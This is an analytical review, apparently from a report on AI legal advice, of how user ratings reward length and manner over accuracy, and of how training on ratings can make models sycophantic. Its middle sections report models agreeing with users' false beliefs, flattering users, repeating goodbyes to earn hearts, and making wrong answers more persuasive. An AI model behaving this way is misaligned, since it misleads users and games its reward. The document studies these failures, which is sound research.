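A program measured each answer's length, counted its headings, lists and bold passages, and noted any table, emoji or link. One AI model classified the answer's tone as positive, negative or neither, and its wording as assertive, tentative or neither. Another, GLM 5.2, scored its factual accuracy from 0 to 10. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct, a 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or invented. About 40% of answers scored 10, and about 15% scored 3 or lower.

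They then fitted a formula much like Bradley and Terry's, which adds separate contributions from an answer's accuracy, length and other features to get its appeal. The formula also gives each of the 105 models a fixed amount, which accounts for whatever users consistently like or dislike about it that the other measures don't capture. The weight on length therefore depends on how votes change when a model writes more than it usually does, not on whether popular models are wordy. The weights can vary by user and by kind of question.

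The table shows the results for a user with average tastes and an average question. In each row the two answers are identical in every other measured respect, and the user doesn't reject both.

| Comparison | First answer wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy 10 against 9 | 53% |
| Accuracy 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy 10 against 5 | 62% |
| Accuracy 7 against 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
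| Has a table | 54% |
| Has emoji | 52% |
| Positive tone | 51% |
| Tentative wording | 48% |

Fradkin and colleagues conclude that users value accuracy most. That is clearly true at the bottom of the scale, where an answer scored 0 almost never beats one scored 7. Accuracy matters much less near the top, where users choose a perfect answer over one with a minor error only slightly more than half the time.

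### A longer answer against a more accurate one

Suppose that answer A scores 10 for accuracy and answer B scores 7 but is one standard deviation longer. In the units of the formula (log-odds), the lower accuracy costs B 0.29 and the extra length gains it 0.39. So

appeal of B − appeal of A = 0.39 − 0.29 = 0.10

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.10)) ≈ 52.5%

The longer, less accurate answer wins slightly more often than it loses. But one standard deviation is a big difference in length. The shortest tenth of answers had 81 tokens or fewer, and the longest tenth had at least 1,700 (a token is a word or part of one). If the logarithm of length follows a bell curve, an answer one standard deviation longer is about three times as long. An answer scored 7 would have to be about 2.4 times as long as a perfect answer to win against it as often as it loses.

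Extra length can't realistically make up for a serious error. If B scored 3 instead of 7, it would win only 29% of the time at three times the length. By the same calculation, it would need to be about 50 times as long to win half the time.

These figures describe an average user, and few users may be close to that average. In the main version of the model, 16% of users give accuracy no weight. Another version, which divides users into three groups, predicted votes somewhat better. In that version, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it more than five times the average. If those weights apply to the gap between a 10 and a 7, the first two groups choose almost at random and the third picks the perfect answer about 82% of the time.

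The three groups may reflect differences between votes rather than between people. Fradkin and colleagues could link only some votes to the same voter, so they can't separate lasting differences between users from differences between votes. The same person might catch a mistake about cooking and miss one about leases. If so, accuracy has little weight on average because most votes come from people who can't see the error, but it has a lot of weight in the minority of cases where they can. That would fit the model clients, who noticed when an adviser didn't answer their question but didn't always notice when the answer was wrong.

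Accuracy also counted for less on questions where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. A shift of one standard deviation in that direction reduced the penalty for inaccuracy by 42%, so that a perfect answer beat one scored 7 only 54% of the time. Requests for legal advice are probably often of this kind, since a full answer about an eviction has several parts and suits headings and lists.

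### Tone, confidence and bedside manner

In the earlier formula, a was the weight on competence and b the weight on manner. If manner means a positive tone, b is 0.04, while a is 0.29 for the step from 7 to 10 and about 1.0 for the step from 3 to 7. A positive tone would make up for less than a third of the difference between a 9 and a 10. The Arena votes therefore suggest that users punish gross errors, barely separate good answers from perfect ones, and care more about length and some kinds of formatting than about a positive tone. They don't support the broader claim that users reward a pleasant tone more than accuracy.

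Tone appears to matter less than simpler counts had suggested. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but those answers may also have been longer or come from better models. When LMArena controlled for length, formatting and the identity of the model, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only about an eighth of the coefficient for length. The small effect also fits the experiment on receptive rewrites, where changing the manner of advice originally written by a language model added little.

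Tone is only one part of manner, though. Fradkin and colleagues did not measure whether an answer agrees with the user, which made a large difference in the experiments on personal conflicts, or whether it shows an understanding of the user's situation. If one model consistently shows such understanding, the formula counts the resulting popularity as part of the model's fixed amount, not as an effect of manner.

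Confidence also seems to matter less than earlier work implied. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,000 Arena votes from the summer of 2024 with an AI model's judgment of which answer showed more of various traits. On a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement, structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10. The paper tested each trait separately, so the score for confidence could partly reflect length or correctness. In the model that holds accuracy and length constant, an assertive answer beats a tentative one only about 51% of the time.

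A confident style may appeal to people by making answers seem more accurate. Hosking and colleagues found in 2024 that raters judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. Reward models can also prefer confident answers. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested several reward models on pairs of answers with controlled differences in style, and found that they preferred verbose and confident language when given no information about the user.

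### Whose accuracy, and whose votes

The accuracy scores came from an AI judge and are noisy. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore 1,400 comparisons. The two judges put an answer in the same broad band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time, but the second agreed with only 46% of the first judge's middle-band ratings. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller than it is, so the 57% may understate how much users care about real accuracy.

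Errors that the judge missed could have the opposite effect. An answer with a subtle legal mistake may have scored 10, and if voters also missed the mistake, the study would have no record of it.

The judge was also told to ignore length and helpfulness and score only factual correctness. But competence in legal advice includes completeness. An answer that explained the tenant's court papers correctly but omitted the deadline for a reply could earn a perfect score. A longer answer that included the deadline would get credit for it only through the weight on length. Some of the apparent preference for long answers may therefore be a sensible preference for complete ones.

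Arena's users aren't legal clients. An AI model classed 38% of their questions as seeking information, 19% as writing, 16% as practical guidance and 13% as coding. Someone who asks for code can run it, and some people probably test the models with questions they already know the answers to. Both groups would find it easier to judge accuracy than the tenant did. But Arena's voters have nothing at stake, and a tenant facing eviction would presumably read more carefully.

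The votes are also from 2024 and 2025, and the models have improved a great deal since. If serious errors are now rarer, more comparisons will be between a good answer and a slightly better one, where votes are least informative about accuracy. Longer answers still seem to have an advantage. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were close in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. These figures don't control for accuracy, so the longer answers may also have been better.

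### What people say they want

Users say they care about facts, even though they reliably reward length. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated how important various qualities of an AI response were to them, from 0 to 100. Being factual and informative averaged 89, almost level with being helpful and relevant (90) and far above reflecting the person's own values (54). Each participant then held several conversations. In the first turn of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100.

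Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association with these scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in the same conversation scored 5.6 points higher, after adjustment for other features and for which model wrote it. Scores were 3.7 points higher for relevance to the question and 1.9 points higher for lists and headings, but 2.1 points lower for refusals and disclaimers.

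People's priorities also barely predicted which measurable features they rewarded. Chen and colleagues used one feature of the text as a proxy for each quality, such as the density of numbers and names for being factual. On average, participants who gave a quality higher priority did not put detectably more weight on the matching feature.

Another result suggests that people do know what they want. Participants who cared about a quality gave higher scores to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. Their stated priorities were real, but concerned how an answer seemed. Longer answers seemed more factual and informative, so a person who sincerely wants the facts but can't check them may use length as a sign of them, much as the negligence claimants took a tall pile of letters as a sign of hard work.

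Chen and colleagues couldn't determine how often length is a misleading sign, because they had no measure of whether the answers were true and the survey treated "factual and informative" as a single quality. Longer answers are often more informative, and the typical answer was only 57 words long, so many participants may have been right to want more.

Requests about length were easier to match to behaviour. About 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores, so people seem able to report a preference about something they can see, such as length.

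### Votes on legal questions

No published study appears to have estimated the weight users give to accuracy on legal questions alone. The nearest evidence concerns formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Arena. On questions about law and justice, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 44% higher odds of winning, enough to raise an even chance to 59%. The increase in odds was 22% across all topics, enough to raise an even chance to 55%, and 39% on requests for advice.

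These estimates are less precise than the overall one, and the ranking of topics could be partly chance. The estimates for bold text also partly reflect other features of the answers, since heavily formatted answers tend to be long. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length and vocabulary to the analysis of all topics, the figure for bold fell from 20% to 11%. They did not measure accuracy, and they stress that it's impossible to tell from the votes whether bold text sways people or better answers use more of it.

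In legal advice, putting a tenant's two-week deadline in bold makes a good answer better because the tenant is less likely to overlook it, but putting "no action needed" in bold makes a bad answer more dangerous. A user who doesn't know the rule would reward both equally when voting.

In the fuller analysis, bold text raised a response's odds of winning the vote by 16% when users had asked a single question, but by only 3% when they had asked two or more. Follow-up questions may lead people to pay more attention to substance, although users who ask them may differ from the rest to begin with. People with a real legal problem would probably ask several.

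Lawyers are among the users who vote on AI answers. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 side-by-side comparisons and found that people in different professions preferred different models. If lawyers prefer a different model, that could reflect better judgment of the law, or only that legal professionals use AI heavily for drafting. Findeis and colleagues provide more direct evidence on expertise. They examined 10,000 comparisons that two experts and two non-experts had each judged, and found that both groups favoured the same traits. The association between verbosity and preference was 0.30–0.32 for the experts and 0.37 for the non-experts, so the experts' preference for longer answers was only about a sixth weaker.

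### Popular models and accurate answers

In July 2026 Arena began scoring models on whether the claims in their answers are true according to credible online sources. These scores help show whether users' votes might still rank models by accuracy, as client ratings might rank advice offices. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between the scores and users' preferences, and called the two "largely orthogonal". The low correlation isn't entirely the voters' fault, because a model can score well by saying almost nothing, which users rightly dislike.

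Choosing the right model would solve only part of the problem. In the data that Fradkin and colleagues used, differences between models' averages accounted for 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest was among answers by the same model. Some of that comes from harder questions and from noise in the judge's scores, but a tenant who picks the most accurate model available can still get one of its bad answers.

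Fradkin and colleagues also simulated a service tailored to each user's tastes. For every question, it chose from ten models' answers the one the formula predicted that user would like best. Simulated users preferred this answer to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular model, 65% of the time. The models the service picked scored lower on average on a benchmark index of ability, at 63 against 70.

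Telling Gemini about a user's tastes in style worked about as well, with a predicted win rate of 68%. Nearly all of that gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and very little from accuracy, as expected from instructions about style. Links alone contributed 42%. No real users voted on these answers, and the formula counts a link whether or not it works. In legal advice, a citation to a case that doesn't exist is like a broken link, and a reader who doesn't check it can't tell it from a real one.

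## What happens when models are trained on ratings

Training searches many possible answers for the ones people will rate highest, as the simulated service did on a small scale when it chose each user's favourite from ten answers. Such a search can turn a slight bias into a large one. Suppose 55% of people prefer a friendly answer to a curt one when the two are otherwise identical. The friendly answer gets a slightly higher reward every time, so enough training will make the model friendly nearly every time. Whether this does harm depends on how friendliness and correctness are correlated in the answers the model can write.

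### Picking the best-rated of sixteen answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward is to have a model write n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest reward. As before, the reward is aC + bM, where C is an answer's correctness and M is its manner. Both are in standard deviations from the average of the answers the model would write to that question. Suppose that C and M each follow a bell curve and have a correlation of ρ.

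The correlation between correctness and the reward is then (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ). An answer one standard deviation above average in reward is, on average, that many standard deviations above average in correctness. The best-rated of n answers exceeds the average reward by the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, so

expected change in correctness = (a + bρ) / √(a² + b² + 2abρ) × (expected maximum of n draws)

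For 16 answers, the expected maximum is about 1.77 standard deviations, which is the expected gain in correctness from choosing the most correct answer. If raters give manner twice the weight of correctness (a = 1, b = 2) and the two are unrelated (ρ = 0), the fraction is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Correctness still rises by 0.79 standard deviations, but that is less than half of the possible gain.

If ρ = −0.6, the fraction is −0.2/√2.6, or −0.12, and correctness falls by about 0.22. A longer search lowers it further. This happens even though raters like correct answers, because they like pleasant ones more and the pleasant ones tend to be wrong.

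| Number of answers | Chosen for correctness alone | Chosen by rating, ρ = 0 | Chosen by rating, ρ = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.56 | +0.25 | −0.07 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.79 | −0.22 |
| 1,000 | +3.24 | +1.45 | −0.40 |

People comparing two answers would find a loss of 0.07 hard to notice. With 1,000 answers, the loss is nearly six times as large, yet ratings keep rising as the number of answers grows.

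Correctness falls whenever ρ is below −a/b, which is −0.5 in this example. Since no correlation can be lower than −1, correctness can fall only if b is larger than a. Tone had much less weight than accuracy in the Arena votes, so the votes don't imply that training on them would make answers less accurate overall. But a depends on whether raters can see the error. When they can't, as with the tenant's missed deadline, a is close to zero, and even a slightly negative correlation is enough to reduce correctness.

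### Neglect and conflict

When a is small and ρ is zero, training does little to improve correctness. Raters who don't know about the deadline in the tenant's court papers will like a warm explanation of the papers equally whether or not it includes the deadline. Training on their ratings makes the explanation more pleasant but doesn't change how likely it is to omit the deadline.

When ρ is negative, more pleasant answers tend to be less correct. Suppose a client asks whether to sue a former employer, and the time limit for the claim ran out a year ago. The correct answer is that the claim is hopeless, but an answer that offers some hope is nicer to read. Training on ratings would then move the model towards encouraging the claim, and the client might spend money on it.

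The correlation ρ describes what a particular model tends to write, and it can change. A model that can deliver bad news kindly will produce more answers that are both warm and correct, which brings ρ closer to zero or makes it positive.

An average can hide the conflict. Suppose ρ is −0.6 for the 10% of questions that come from people with hopeless claims, and zero for the rest. Picking the best-rated of 16 answers would raise average correctness by about 0.69, so a test that reported only the average would show better advice, even though those people would get worse advice than before.

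Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general version of the formula that doesn't need bell curves. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let U be the share of the model's possible answers that score no higher than this one. Keeping the best of n answers changes the rate of agreement by

n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

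where Cov is the covariance. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it is overrepresented among the top-scoring answers. Under light training, the test is simpler still, and depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated n new replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

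The mathematics also suggests that training on ratings harms better models less. The change in agreement is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the model's answers that agreed with a false belief before training. If a model almost never agrees with a false belief, there are few agreeing answers to select.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that models become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from the person who asked the question than on ratings from independent judges, because the asker may share the misconception that the answer endorses. They did not test this. If it is true, when a tenant believes no rent is due, the tenant's approval of an answer is a worse training signal than a stranger's rating of the same answer.

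### Hearts and thumbs

Two companies have described training models on ratings from the people who asked the questions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training for Meta's chatbot, where users can mark a reply with a heart and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts, then trained three versions of a language model. The versions had the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) and differed only in the weight on hearts. At each step the model wrote four answers and learned from the best-scoring one. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

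| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training can reinforce a behavior just because it earns the reward. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so replies that said "bye" had received about twice as many hearts as the average reply. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who hadn't finished.

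Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, so helpfulness seems to have fallen more because training on hearts left less training for it than because the two rewards conflicted. The helpfulness score is a reward model's prediction based on expert annotators' choices, and the study did not measure factual errors separately. But the researchers note that the reward model for hearts seemed poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which means that its a was small in the terms used here.

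Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions. Many of those questions were probably offers of further help, but a legal adviser who stops asking questions also stops learning facts such as the date on the court papers.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI says it began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version.

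The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In the formula, adding the thumbs ratings would have raised b relative to a.

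Before OpenAI released the update, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. A user trial like this was unlikely to catch the problem, because it counts some of the same thumbs-up ratings that the training had aimed to increase.

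In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published in the days after the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In legal advice, that would help with mistakes the client eventually discovers, but not with a fault in a will that is discovered after the client's death.

Meta's experiment changed only the weight on hearts, so that change caused the differences. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so it is unknown how much user ratings contributed to the problem.

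### Training models to sound warmer

Neither company published a count of factual errors, but Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) counted such errors in an experiment for *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with more empathy and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewrites.

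This training used no ratings. It corresponds to a reward with a = 0, which reduces the formula to ρ times the expected maximum. If correctness falls when training targets only manner, then manner and correctness conflict.

Correctness did fall. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.)

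The gap widened when users expressed emotions or stated wrong beliefs. The warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals' when the user expressed sadness, 11 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user stated a wrong belief and expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

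Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed most of the damage. The researchers also retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals', so retraining on this material was not harmful in itself.

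Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that last conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. The warmth study did not include a model trained on the original replies, with no warmth or coldness added. Shi and colleagues trained three models of 7–8 billion parameters on such replies, using 15,870 conversations from the same source. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged across the three models.

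| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Plain replies did as much damage as warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage came mainly from the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

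However, their models were all small. In the warmth study, errors on factual questions rose in models of every size, but only the smallest model also scored lower on the standard test of broad knowledge. Cold training left two larger models roughly as accurate as before and improved the third. Chat data may harm small models whatever its tone, while the harm to larger models may come mainly from the warmth. Testing larger models on unaltered replies would settle this, but neither paper did so.

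### Training for warmth and accuracy together

Shi and colleagues then tried a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version, every reply was warm. Another matched the tone to the task: direct for mathematics, logic and law; firm when users held mistaken views; professional for medicine and safety; and warm for emotional support.

The all-warm version averaged 76% on the factual test of common falsehoods and 64% on the one of medical questions, both the same as before training to the nearest percentage point. Two of the three models scored higher for empathy in counselling, and the third scored lower. So training a model to be warm needn't make it less accurate, at least when the training examples resemble the questions it will face.

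The all-warm version did worse on honesty, measured by a test that puts a model under pressure and checks whether it contradicts what it says it believes without pressure. The average score was 50% before training, 35% in the all-warm version and 52% in the version that matched tone to task. This test has only 125 items, and its scores also swung widely in the other training runs. But it is the closest of the eleven tests to telling a client that a claim is hopeless, since the model has to say something unwelcome that it has the knowledge to say. The version with matched tones scored slightly lower on other tests, with 74% on common falsehoods and 61% on medical questions.

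In a preliminary trial, Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with a reward centred on empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. They ran the trial once, on one model.

Other work suggests that warmth and reliability can coexist. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a training method that made models warmer and safer, though they scored modestly lower on a test of general knowledge. In the experiment on receptive rewrites, models kept their verdicts when they wrote the answer first and then adjusted its manner.

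Another approach is to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from making such agreement more common, while changing the trained model as little as possible. They did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Applying the penalty requires a person or program that can identify the belief as false, which is easy for "the Earth is flat" but takes a housing lawyer for "no rent is due because the landlord neglected repairs".

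### Answers that become more convincing

A model might also learn to make its wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened under ordinary training. Their model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. They trained it with a reward model based on Arena votes, then gave people three minutes to judge whether its answers were right. Training raised the approval rate by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed the share of answers that were correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which people accepted its answers rose from 47% to 70%. The researchers found similar results with a different reward model and in a programming task.

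The result is now weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score how an argument sounded but could not check it.

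Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and added step-by-step reasoning. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. They also accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading answers.

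The flaw is relevant to legal advice because a reward model without the passage, much like a tenant without the court's rules, can judge only whether an argument sounds right. The comparison is imperfect, since the language model in the original experiment didn't have the passage either, while a current model can draw on a good deal of law and look up more. Still, the rerun suggests that the same training can improve correctness or fail to, depending on whether the judge can check the answer.

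Later and much larger experiments tested selection on real people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports studies of 76,977 UK adults in which language models tried to change participants' minds on political issues. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion. In some conversations, they generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This is the procedure in the formula, with persuasion in place of ratings.

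In open models, selection made the conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss is small, but selection clearly caused it, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Selection also led the models to make more factual claims, and people found conversations with more claims more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were therefore probably a by-product of making more claims, which means a reward can increase falsehoods without favouring them.

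Persuading someone about a policy is a different aim from advising a client, who usually wants to understand their situation. But training on ratings could plausibly encourage the same habit of adding claims, because Arena's voters favour longer answers and the participants who rated answers for facts seemed to take length as a sign of facts.

### From general questions to legal advice

None of these experiments measured the accuracy of legal advice. Shi and colleagues included 500 legal examples in their training set, but none of their eleven tests was about law. The closest evidence is the 8.6-point rise in errors on medical exam questions after warmth training, and the later results from small models make it uncertain whether other models and methods would show a similar rise.

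Warm models performed worst under conditions that are common in legal advice. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that their tests may overstate the risk if people rarely combine personal disclosures, emotions and factual questions in one message. But a person facing eviction could easily include all three in a short message, along with a mistaken belief about the law.

Distress doesn't always push a model towards agreement, however. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to test questions, their models became more honest under pressure in all six versions tested, but less accurate at medical reasoning in five of them. One untrained model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the question. A cautious response to a desperate tenant could likewise leave out the deadline.

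Current models may be less vulnerable than those in the experiments. If they make fewer false claims of their own and repeat fewer of their users', selecting for high ratings would reinforce fewer errors. Developers also now combine many reward signals. But Wu and colleagues reviewed models released up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest ones. Legal questions also leave more room for error than general knowledge does, since the answer may depend on the place, the date and facts the user hasn't mentioned.

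Like the accuracy scores for Arena's answers, the factual tests in these experiments don't check whether advice is complete, so they would miss an omission such as the tenant's deadline.

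## How far expert review can be trusted

A housing lawyer who compared the tenant's court papers with the adviser's notes would probably notice the missing deadline, so the obvious remedy for ratings that miss errors is to ask experts. Legal aid authorities in England and Wales have used peer review for this purpose since 2005. AI developers ask professionals to compare models' answers or to write criteria for marking them.

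### Twelve files and one overall mark

Under the Legal Aid Agency's current *Independent Peer Review Process Document* (2026), reviewers are experienced practitioners in the area they review, which can be crime, family, housing, immigration and asylum, or mental health. An independent expert trains them and monitors the marks they give. The 2025 version names the expert as Avrom Sherr, who designed the scheme and co-wrote the model client study.

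Providers can expect a review every three to five years, or sooner if the agency has concerns. A program picks 15 closed cases at random, and the reviewer reads the first 12 on the list. Providers can't choose or swap files. The agency doesn't tell reviewers why it selected a provider, and reviewers don't normally review firms in their own region. A review takes up to 14 hours including the report, or about 70 minutes a file.

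The criteria cover the information the provider gathered, the advice it gave on that basis and the steps it then took. In 2025, civil work had one set of criteria and crime had another, with extra guidance for each area of law. Now each area has its own criteria sheet.

The reviewer marks every file from 1 (excellence) to 5 (failure in performance), then gives the provider an overall mark on the same scale. The overall mark is a professional judgement rather than an average of the file marks. The agency explains that every client needs a competent service, so good work in some files "will not necessarily balance poor work in others".

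An overall mark of 4 or 5 is a breach of contract. The provider has 28 days to challenge it, and the original reviewer and a senior colleague consider the challenge. If the mark stands, the provider pays for the review. A different reviewer, who doesn't know the reason for the second review, then reads a new set of files, usually about six months later. A second low mark is a fundamental breach. The agency can impose sanctions after either review, and for a mark of 5 these can include ending the contract. The agency also publishes confirmed marks.

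According to the agency, statistical research found that 12 files give at least 97.5% confidence that the mark reflects the provider's overall quality. But a sample of 12 detects common failings much better than rare ones. If a quarter of a provider's files contained a serious error, the sample would miss all of them 3% of the time (0.75¹²), compared with 28% if one file in ten did (0.9¹²). The research looked at how many files to review, so it can't show whether another reviewer would have given the same mark.

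### Two reviewers with different pass marks

Sherr and Paterson (2008), in *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, explain why the scheme relies on files. Watching lawyers in court is impractical because hearings are often postponed and judges are reluctant to assess the lawyers who appear before them. Model clients can test only parts of the work. Reviewing files is cheaper and less intrusive.

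Reviewers get through fewer files when the list of criteria is long, and they mark less consistently when it is too long or too short. Trial and error suggested about twenty criteria. Reviewers using the civil list assess, for example, how legally correct and comprehensive the advice was, whether it came in time, and whether the adviser's work harmed the client's position in any way.

A shared list isn't enough to make reviewers agree. In a Scottish pilot, two trained reviewers marked files from the Public Defence Solicitors' Office for nine months, and one failed far more files than the other. The organisers compared files that both had marked and found two reasons. If a file didn't show whether the solicitor had dealt with a point, one reviewer always marked the point as impossible to assess. The other assumed the work was satisfactory unless something in the file suggested a problem or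 the point mattered to the case. They also had different pass marks, with one passing any minimally adequate work and the other expecting more.

The reviewers hadn't disagreed about the law, so legal knowledge alone couldn't have resolved their disagreement. At a meeting, the participants chose the lower pass mark, the competence of a solicitor of ordinary skill, which is also the Scottish test for negligence. England and Wales did not adopt that test. After the meeting, the markers assessed further files with a high degree of uniformity.

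A larger Scottish programme then reviewed 7,122 civil files. Where two reviewers marked the same file, they gave it the same overall score in two-thirds of cases and agreed on whether it should pass in over 85%. This sounds reassuring, but about 80% of all files received the middle mark, 10% failed and 10% received a higher mark. Two reviewers who handed out marks at random in those proportions would often agree:

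same band: 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.66

same pass or fail decision: 0.90² + 0.10² = 0.82

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the pass or fail decision, 85% agreement, with 82% expected by chance, gives κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. The true κ may be higher, since agreement was over 85% and the double-marked files may have varied more in quality than the rest. Sherr and Paterson also called their analysis preliminary. Even so, their figures are weak evidence that two reviewers would reach the same verdict on a particular file.

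A provider's mark should be more reliable than the mark for a single file, because some of a reviewer's misjudgements cancel out over 12 files. Strictness doesn't cancel out, since the same person normally marks all 12, so the independent expert's monitoring and the right to challenge a mark both matter. Of 86 challenges that providers in England and Wales had made by December 2006, 15 led to a better mark and none to a worse one.

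### Law professors compare answers

In the experiment with ChatGPT and three lawyers, lay readers preferred the model's legal advice, and nobody checked whether they were right to. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar choice to experts. Sixteen contract law professors from 14 US law schools submitted questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. One was whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can withdraw the offer when the swimmers are halfway through.

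Each professor answered ten questions that others had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40 questions at a similar length. NotebookLM could consult the course textbook. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing the source and chose the one they would rather give a student.

The 16 judges chose the AI answer in 75% of comparisons between AI and a professor. Every judge favoured AI overall, and the least enthusiastic chose it 56% of the time. Judges could also flag an answer as harmful to a student's learning. On average across judges and answers, they flagged AI answers 3.5% of the time and professors' answers 12.1% of the time. The rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

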